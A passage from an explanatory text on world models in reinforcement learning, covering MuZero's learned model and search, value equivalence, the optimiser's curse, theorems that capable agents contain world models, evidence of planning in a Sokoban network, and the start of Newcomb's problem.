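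- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The policy gives each action a probability, and the value estimates the total reward still to come.

To look three moves ahead, the program applies h once and g three times. It never produces a picture of the future board.

MuZero is trained on games it has played. Starting from a stored position, the training procedure runs the model forward for five steps, using the actions MuZero took in the game. It compares each predicted reward with the actual reward, and each predicted policy with the share of search effort spent on each move. It compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and in Atari with the rewards of the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce the errors. The hidden state doesn't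 have to match the real position or contain enough information to reconstruct it.

AlphaZero uses the rules during its search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero checks legality only for moves from the actual position. Deeper in the search tree, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value.

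The dynamics function returns a single next state instead of a probability for each of several possible states, so the tree has no chance nodes. The value can still reflect uncertainty because it estimates an average over what may happen.

### One round of search

Like MC-AIXI-CTW, MuZero explores one line of play at a time and uses the results to decide where to look next. Each round starts from the current position and repeatedly selects the action with the highest

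Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × c × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier rounds that took action a in state s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(s, a) is the probability the learned policy gives to a. N(s, a) counts those earlier rounds, and N(s) is the total over all actions in s. The factor c is 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653)/19,652), which grows slowly and is only 1.29 after 800 rounds.

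When the round reaches an action that the search hasn't tried, the program calls g once for the reward and the new hidden state, and f once for that state's policy and value. It then goes back along the line, adds up the rewards and the final value, and updates the average for every action on the line. If an action's nine earlier results average 0.50 and the new one is 0.70, the average becomes 0.52. After the last round, the program chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each possible move.

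For example, suppose a position has three moves and the search has completed a hundred rounds:

| Move | Policy P | Rounds so far | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.34 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The search tries A in the next round. Move C's score is only its bonus, because untried moves start with an average of 0. If the averages for A and B stay where they are, the search won't try C until about round 1,800, but MuZero used only 800 rounds per move in board games and 50 in Atari. So the policy effectively prunes C. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this can discard the best move. If C is a strong sacrifice that the policy underrates, MuZero will miss it.

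MC-AIXI-CTW's formula gives untried actions an unlimited bonus, so its search tries every action at least once. On an empty Go board, trying every first move would take 361 of the 800 rounds. MuZero avoids this by relying on what it has learned about which moves tend to be good. During training in board games, it also adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search, which gives moves like C an occasional chance. If the search then finds that C is good, training raises C's probability in the policy.

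### Results, and later agents with learned models

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly surpassed it in Go. On the usual Atari scale, where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score over 57 games was 2,041%. In 42 of those games it beat R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned to play without a model of the game.

The model also worked in much longer searches than those used in training. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second, and it still played as well as a program that searched with the real rules. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about a hundred rounds of search, probably because the model was less accurate than in Go.

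Several prominent agents of 2025 and 2026 also learn a model, but most predict more than MuZero does. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learns to reconstruct its observations as well as predict rewards. It trains on futures its model generates, then acts without searching. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone and also found diamonds, but only in a small share of its attempts.

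Other agents plan towards a picture of the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video to predict an abstract summary of what a camera would see. After training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple pick-and-place tasks on robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its data. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM work similarly. They usually plan with the cross-entropy method, which samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the handful whose predicted endings look most like the goal, samples new ones near those, and repeats.

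Some recent systems train one network both to predict the world and to choose actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls them world-action models and notes that researchers now use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators.

### Value equivalence

A model can be wrong about the world and still lead to the right decisions. Suppose the true probabilities for tomorrow are 30% dry, 60% rain and 10% hail, and the farmer's crop will be worth 100 if the day is dry and 20 if it rains or hails. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. A model that swaps the probabilities of rain and hail also gives 44, so it is as good as the true model for this decision.

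Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, they considered the one-step calculation

E[r + γ × v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the average is over what the model predicts if the agent follows π. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in the sets, from every state.

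Whether two models are equivalent depends on the sets used to compare them. Suppose the farmer also owns a greenhouse, which hail would damage at a cost of 50 and which she can protect for 10. The true chance of hail is 10%, so protecting the greenhouse would save her only 5 on average and isn't worth it. In the swapped model, the chance is 60% and the average saving is 30, so she would protect it. The two models are therefore equivalent for the crop but not for the greenhouse.

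The probabilities of the three kinds of weather add up to one, so any two of them determine the third. The correct value of the crop determines the chance of a dry day, and the correct value of the greenhouse determines the chance of hail. A model that gets both values right must therefore have all three probabilities right. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left.

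The usual training method, maximum likelihood, picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. When a model is too small to describe everything, this method may use the limited capacity for details that affect no decision, and so miss a model of the same size that would have been exactly right for planning. Grimm and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence in a small maze of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Training for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the model was small.

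They also described MuZero as an application of the principle, since it learns to predict rewards, values and policies along sequences of actions. But it learns from only a sample of these sequences, mostly ones it was likely to play.

### Plans that MuZero would not have chosen

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how far the equivalence extends. They trained 80 MuZero agents on cart-pole, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the sequence actually produced.

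The predictions for the agents' own behaviour were nearly perfect a step or two ahead and got steadily worse further out. Among all possible short action sequences, the errors were larger for those the agent was less likely to choose. In cart-pole and the moon landing, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent adopted later, so an agent may fail to recognise an improvement even when its search finds one.

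This is the lever agent's problem in a milder form, with predictions that are good on the usual path and unreliable off it.

The researchers then replaced the learned policy with one that treated all actions equally, so that the search could explore freely. They also replaced the learned values with random playouts inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. Free search worked to some extent in cart-pole and failed completely in the other two games. It did far better when it used the real rules instead of the model. When the researchers restored the learned policy, searching with the model improved on the policy alone in cart-pole and the moon landing, but not in Breakout.

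The learned policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among the actions that the model predicts well. He and colleagues speculated that the model adds little to MuZero's ability to find better policies, and that its main benefit may be a richer way of representing values. That may be true of their three games, but it fits less well with Go, where MuZero played better when it searched longer.

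### Accuracy and good choices

Suppose action A really succeeds with probability 0.60 and action B with probability 0.55.

| | A | B | Average squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | A |
| First model | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.0009 | B |
| Second model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.076 | A |

The first model is about 85 times as accurate by this measure, but it leads to the wrong choice. The second ranks the actions correctly despite very large errors in its predictions for both.

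Accuracy still limits how bad the agent's choice can be: if every estimate is within e of the truth, the chosen action is at most 2e worse than the best one. For the first model that limit is 0.06, and the action chosen with it is 0.05 worse than the best. The second model has no useful limit of this kind. If the agent also had an action C that succeeds with probability 0.70, and both models estimated C correctly, the agent would choose C using the first model but still choose A using the second.

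In practice, nobody can check every estimate that a search might use. Designers measure average error on recorded data, but a low average doesn't rule out a large error on one important action. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the resulting problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Designers train the model to predict the next state and then use it to earn reward, but accurate predictions don't guarantee high reward.

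"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment on a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176. The experimenters adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data slightly improved. Because this was a deliberate attack, it shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. The paper also compares 1,000 ordinary cart-pole models and 2,400 models of a running robot. On test data that covered the full range of situations, the more accurate models didn't clearly earn more reward.

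Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found a similar gap in a newer kind of model, which predicts a summary of the next image. In the simulated task PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. One further pass through the training data reduced prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error kept falling but the success rate stayed flat. Among the fifteen models from all five passes, the correlation between error and success rate was −0.01.

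Later passes didn't raise the success rate even when it had room to rise. When the block started in a part of the table that the training data rarely covered, the original model succeeded only 80% of the time, and again all the improvement came from the first pass. In a different task, finding a way through a doorway, a 93% reduction in error brought no measurable gain. Cheung and He caution that a single evaluation can't detect changes smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they may have missed small benefits.

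A model's predictions can become more accurate while the planner using them earns less reward. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, a 2026 paper on a simulated moon landing, prediction error kept falling while the planner's reward could rise, peak and then collapse. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes experiments that trained agents to predict observations, but paired some of the agents with the wrong observations. Those agents predicted much worse, yet kept a substantial part of the improvement in task performance. Some of the benefit that designers credit to a better world model may therefore come from the extra training.

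A model that lacks a rare but decisive rule has the same gap. If the rule matters in one position out of a thousand, the model can be right 99.9% of the time and still lose whenever the rule comes up. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) documents this problem in game programs written by a language model. The programs pass a check on sampled moves because the sample can easily miss the rare rule.

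### The optimiser's curse

A search makes prediction errors worse because it favors plans that the agent overestimates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. If the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. With a thousand plans, the figure rises to 3.2.

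Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named the effect and argued that it may explain why executives distrust their analysts' forecasts. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

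The curse disappoints the agent without harming it when all the plans are equally good, but it leads to bad choices when the model estimates some plans more accurately than others. Suppose the agent knows that a familiar plan is worth exactly 5. Nine unfamiliar plans are each worth 4, but the agent's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of the nine estimates averages 6.2 and exceeds 5 about 93% of the time, so the agent will usually reject the better plan for one that its model overrates.

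The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true values of such plans have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

With m = 4, τ = 1 and σ = 1.5, an estimate of 6.2 falls to 4.7, and the agent keeps the familiar plan. It now makes the wrong choice about 13% of the time instead of 93%.

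Readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about this remedy, asked whether the correction ever changes a decision. If every plan has the same prior and the same σ, it doesn't, because all the estimates shrink by the same proportion and the same plan still ranks first. The correction can change the decision when some estimates are less reliable than others, which is normal for a learned model. The agent then needs a measure of how unreliable each estimate is, and models often provide a poor one in unfamiliar situations.

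An exact Bayesian agent such as AIXI needs no separate correction, because its expected utilities already account for all its evidence. Under its own prior, it should not expect its actions to turn out worse than it predicted, though they may if that prior is wrong.

### When more search makes things worse

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the curse in planners that use DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. A planner can fail because it never tries a good plan, or because its model scores a bad plan above a good one. To tell these failures apart, they took tasks with a known solution and checked how the model would have scored that solution.

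In PushT, the planner failed 20 of 64 development tasks with DINO-WM. In 17 of those failures, the model scored the known solution above every recorded plan from the search, so the planner would have chosen that solution if the search had found it. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model never scored the known solution above what the planner had found. The scoring method ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when the researchers applied it to images of what really happened, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when they applied it to the model's predictions.

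Making the search four times as large therefore brought the real outcome closer to the goal in only one of the two settings, the one where the planner had been missing good plans. In Metaworld, the researchers got better results without the model. They had the robot carry out the average of the actions in the 30 recorded demonstrations that started and ended most like the task at hand. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

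When the researchers reduced only the numerical precision of the PushT models, the failures changed from missed plans to badly scored ones. This is good evidence that the model's errors, rather than the tasks, cause the difference.

The most practical remedy is to keep the search close to situations like those in the model's training data. MuZero's policy happens to do this, and some methods do it deliberately by starting the search from demonstrations. Many methods that learn from fixed recordings penalize plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can also try the plans it overrates and learn from the results, though this helps less when the first attempt can do permanent damage.

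Re-estimating the winning plan's value with data that wasn't used to choose it removes the bias in simple cases. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows how this can fail. In its example, the model is accurate and well calibrated on the available data but has the wrong form. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit lies where data are sparse, and its true benefit is zero. A second model of the same form would make the same mistake, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

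Remedies for objective mismatch change how the model is trained. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near the best known path, which helped when data were scarce but required knowing that path in advance. Value-aware methods weight each error by how much it changes the estimated value of a plan. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) criticises the habit of judging robots' world models by the quality of their predicted video and argues for measuring how well they support decisions.

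### One goal or many

These remedies fit the predictor more closely to the agent's current goal, which makes it less useful for other goals. The chess network that played without search had this weakness when a draw was enough. MuZero has it too. Its training at Go distinguished only wins from losses, so its hidden states might not record the winning margin, which would matter if someone wanted it to win by as many points as possible. A planner whose goal is given as a picture can be switched to a new goal just by changing the picture.

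Zhu argues for a general world model because a household robot will meet many kitchens and many tasks, and learning a separate model for each would be wasteful. Knowledge of how objects move and how actions affect them is useful for all of these tasks, and a robot can learn much of it from video that wasn't recorded for any particular task. Zhu still doesn't expect a world model to capture everything, only what is useful for the intended range of tasks.

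The best argument for a task-specific model is that no model has unlimited capacity, and a general one can be weakest where a particular task needs it most. The Metaworld planner could accept any goal picture, but its model couldn't distinguish a door that would open from one that would stay half shut. If an agent has one lasting goal and plenty of practice, as in Go, training the predictor for that goal seems clearly right. If an agent's goals will change, a general predictor is the better starting point, provided its designers test it on the choices it leads to and keep the agent's search near the predictor's training data.

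## Agents with no separate predictor

Some agents have no part that predicts what an action will lead to. They choose an action directly from the situation, as the chess network that plays without search does. Researchers call these agents *model-free* and call agents that search with a model, such as MuZero, *model-based*.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces the case for model-free agents to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the room whenever it needs to has little use for a stored description of it, which might be wrong. Brooks proposed that all intelligent behaviour could come from agents that just keep sensing and reacting. Richens and colleagues grant that later progress has largely supported his view, since model-free agents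 now handle a wide range of tasks.

### Predicting only the reward

Curt Welch defended a similar position in April 2011, in an online discussion of Dewey's paper on value learning. He argued that if someone throws a ball into a cluttered room, no machine that fits in the room can predict where the ball will be 20 seconds later. He thought it just as hopeless for a machine to predict what a hundred others of its own complexity will do. In his view, an agent only needs to predict its future reward, and it can do that by recording how well each action has turned out in similar situations.

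Tim Tyler replied that you don't normally know what reward you will get until you know what your circumstances will be. He thought this was why the brain constantly simulates the consequences of possible actions. He also thought simulation was more practical than Welch made it sound, because an agent has to predict only its own future sense data, can use high-level abstractions to do so, and can treat a habit as a single step instead of reconsidering at every moment.

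Welch answered that an agent can calculate expected reward in advance, by working backwards from rewards it has already received. His example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position. Programs of this kind use a rule such as

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

where V(s) is the estimated value of a position, r is the reward received on leaving it, s′ is the position that came next, and α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the program gives a position a 0.4 chance of winning, and the next position turns out to have a 0.6 chance. If α is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.42. Over many games, the final results work their way back to the opening positions.

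TD-Gammon doesn't quite fit the argument, because it picks its move by evaluating the position that each legal move leads to. It needs the rules of backgammon to find those positions, and later versions searched a little further ahead. Q-learning, a method from 1989, is closer to what Welch had in mind. It stores a value Q(s, a) for every action in every situation, so the agent can pick the action with the highest value without knowing what it will lead to.

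For an agent with one lasting goal, Welch seems to be right. The agent's reward depends on its future circumstances, but the stored value already averages over them. Tyler's point matters more when the goal changes. Suppose the farmer has recorded only what each choice was worth to her, not the weather. Waiting has averaged 46.7 and harvesting 60, so she harvests. The next year she grows a crop that needs rain, and waiting is worth 100 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. If she knew the probability of rain was 2/3, she could calculate at once that waiting is worth 73.3. With only last year's averages, it seems she has to start learning again.

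She can still work out from those averages how often it rained. If she remembers that waiting was worth 100 on a dry day and 20 on a wet one, an average of 46.7 means that it rained two times out of three. Similarly, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, its choices alone reveal the probabilities that govern its environment.

### Environment, goals and failure rate

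The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other, though doing so may take many attempts. The environment has no rewards.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its *depth*, n. A goal may also offer alternatives joined by "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

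The *failure rate* δ (delta) limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but it makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

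### Finding the point where the agent switches

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. An experimenter doesn't know this number and wants to find it from the robot's choices. She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left now, and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or
- turn right now, and then have the door open on more than k of them.

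The robot can always return to the door for another push, so its chance of success depends only on the door. Its first turn shows which alternative it has chosen, so the experimenter only needs to watch that turn. She then repeats the test with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Robot with δ = 0 | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
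| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 3, so the experimenter estimates the probability at 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It may therefore first turn left at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4.

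More pushes give a better estimate. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for pushing the door and one for what the door does. With the first turn, m pushes make a goal of depth 2m + 1. If the true probability is p, the theorem guarantees that

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51, which allows 25 pushes, and 0.053 at n = 201, which allows 100. The experimenter can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state until she has the whole model.

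Even an agent that performs poorly has to know a lot if it pursues long goals. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the error is still at most 0.05 at n = 2,001, because in a long series one alternative soon becomes more than ten times as likely as the other, and then even this agent has to choose correctly.

The method resembles Savage's way of measuring beliefs, with the number of openings in place of his coin tosses. But Savage's method gives the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong, as the quota farmer's probably were. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. If they assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible, judged by its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs.

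Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an earlier result of this kind in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator must always respond to a given state in the same way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition, though it would hardly count as a model of the system.

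### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on simulated agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The extraction used a simpler question than the one about the door: would the agent rather aim for a certain number of successes in a row or a certain number of failures in a row? The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

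| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped a lot with agents that had plenty of experience but hardly at all with the least experienced ones, probably because those agents were themselves wrong about the environment and better questions can't correct their errors.

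Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such agents. The extraction still worked, and its average error shrank with goal depth at about the same rate as the theorem's worst-case bound. This is encouraging because real agents are also likely to fail at some goals.

However, the experiment used model-based agents, which had learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the extraction procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent acquires one.

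The procedure would also be hard to use on a realistic agent. This small environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs several questions. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Richens and colleagues hope for methods that scale better, because a model extracted from a capable agent could help people check whether the agent's plans are safe.

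### When an agent can do without a model

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a model. It has to know which action is most likely to bring about what it wants, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that you can't infer anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. Its choices would also be perfect in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world a given result could have any probability from 0 to 1.

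The agent may also know nothing about rare events. Suppose each push has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the door. In a series of 100 pushes, the door has a 90% chance of never opening, so the robot should choose "at most 0". A robot that thought the door was permanently locked would make the same choice. The two robots would have to choose differently only in a series of about 700 pushes or more, where the door is more likely than not to open at least once.

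This matters for an agent that maximises expected utility, because a rare event can be very bad. In the earlier pruning example, a branch with probability 0.001 and utility −10,000 made an option worse than doing nothing. The theorem's agents aim only to maximise the probability of success, and they can do that very well without information about such a branch.

Brooks could also object that the robot has to turn left or right before it has pushed the door. If it could push the door a few hundred times first, it would need no earlier knowledge of the door, only a way of counting the results. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent has to learn as it goes where nobody can learn a good model in advance. They argue that an agent needs the knowledge beforehand if it can't make repeated attempts, for example because a mistake might kill it. This seems a fair division, and Brooks's approach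 still suits the many tasks in which an agent can easily look and correct its mistakes. But the theorem doesn't cover fatal mistakes, since it assumes that the agent can always get back to any state.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because training one means learning a model anyway. They say this removes a key motivation for the model-free approach. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which only limits what a capable agent can be ignorant of. It doesn't show that building an explicit model is the easiest way to train such an agent.

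### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always knows its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent may randomise, the experimenter looks for the k at which a left turn becomes more likely than a right turn. This works only if δ is below 1/2. A robot that tossed a fair coin for its first turn, and then did its best, would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the experimenter could learn nothing about the door from its choices. When δ is below 1/2, the estimate still converges to the true probability, but the guarantee is weaker. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 with 25 pushes and 0.08 with 100, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

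The extension to hidden states covers even a robot with no sensors. If such a robot moves at random for long enough, it will push the door ten times, and the door will open as often as it would for any other robot. After the first turn, moving at random is therefore as good as any other policy, so the first turn is the only decision that matters. To get it right, the robot has to know how likely the door is to open, even though it will never find out whether it reached its goal.

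Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd and gives two reasons why it may not carry over to more natural cases. First, the goals refer to the real states of the world. If they referred to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Second, the agent isn't penalized for taking a long time. If it were, moving at random might no longer be optimal. So the result doesn't show that a capable agent with limited senses must always know the hidden parts of its world.

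Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to handle. "At most three openings in ten pushes" is a long list of alternatives, one for each possible order of openings and failures. The new proof needs only goals with two alternatives, such as one opening or s failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240. A perfect robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures. These two choices place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original bound.

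### Coping with a changed world

The agents in these theorems face new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know if the environment changes instead.

Suppose the farmer looks at a barometer before she decides whether to harvest. She knows from her records that rain tends to follow a low reading, but she can't tell from them whether the barometer affects the weather or the weather affects the barometer. One evening she learns that a child has pushed the needle down by hand. She will ignore the reading if she understands that the weather moves the needle, but if she relies only on the correlation, she will harvest needlessly. To respond correctly to changes like this one, she has to know what causes what.

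Richens and Everitt proved that this holds for almost all decision problems of a certain kind. They considered changes that fix one feature of the world at a set value or shift it by a set amount, and an agent that knows which change has taken place. If the agent decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the causal relations among the features that matter to its utility, along with their probabilities. In the proof, the proportions in the mixture are varied until the best decision switches, much as the experimenter varies k. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

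The proof covers only cases in which the decision doesn't affect the environment. It applies to the farmer and the barometer, but not to a robot that pushes doors open. The 2025 theorem covers the robot, but Richens and colleagues point out that it requires the agent to know less. An agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment if it knows how likely each next state is, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous features causes the other. It would need to know which one is the cause to cope with some changes to the environment.

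### From containing a model to using one

These theorems show that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine a model, but not that the agent uses a model to make those choices. Suppose the farmer leaves her farmhand a note telling him to harvest if a buyer offers a price with a utility above 46.7, and otherwise to wait. The farmhand will choose as she would. Anyone who knows what the crop is worth on wet and dry days can work out from his choices that the probability of rain is 2/3. But the farmhand only compares two numbers and may never have thought about the weather.

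An agent with a long enough list of instructions could in principle handle every goal this way. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show what the agent uses its model for. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network uses a 2019 design called DRC, which has no explicit model and no search procedure. Its memory has the same eight-by-eight layout as the board, and it updates that memory three times before each move. DRC agents play Sokoban better than MuZero.

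Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained simple probes to predict, from the network's memory of each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board, so most of this information must have come from the network.

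The probes' readings usually combined to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate and the agent solved more puzzles. The agent's ability to benefit from this extra time appeared during training together with the internal routes.

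In the most convincing test, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans directly. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered its memory so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the way to start. When they altered the last of the network's three layers, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time and pushed the box along the long route 80.6% of the time. With random alterations of similar size, it did so 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. Altering the first layer had a weaker effect on box routes, with the agent taking the long route 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random alterations.

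This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and consists mainly of examples, such as one in which the network starts on an obvious route, finds it blocked and replaces it with a longer one. The probes read only what the agent expects to happen under its own plan, so they don't show that it could predict the result of any action in any position, as a full model could.

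The Sokoban network gives some support to both sides of the 2011 exchange. Welch had argued that human planning is a learned habit, made up of many smaller ones, rather than part of the brain's basic machinery. The network learned to plan in much this way, since its designers gave it no planner and trained it only to earn reward. But its plans include where the boxes will go, which is the kind of future circumstance Tyler thought an agent would have to predict.

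Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case, because nothing in it happens by chance and the layout of the network's memory matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pacman and in a different type of network that played Sokoban, but they say nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

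## Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem: predicting a choice one is still making

The probes in the Sokoban experiment read a forecast of the agent's own moves. When an agent can predict its own choice, or others can predict it, "the consequences of action a" can mean more than one thing, and the formula for expected utility doesn't show this ambiguity. To compare two actions, the agent has to work out what would follow from each. But it will take only one of them, and which one it takes may be connected with other facts about the world. This difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where somebody else has predicted the agent's choice, and in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent reasons about its own choice.

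### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. The agent knows all this, and also knows that the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

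| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent takes one box, the million is very probably there, and if it takes both, the opaque box is very probably empty. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, the conditional probabilities give

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

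both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

But the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let q be the agent's probability that it is there. Then

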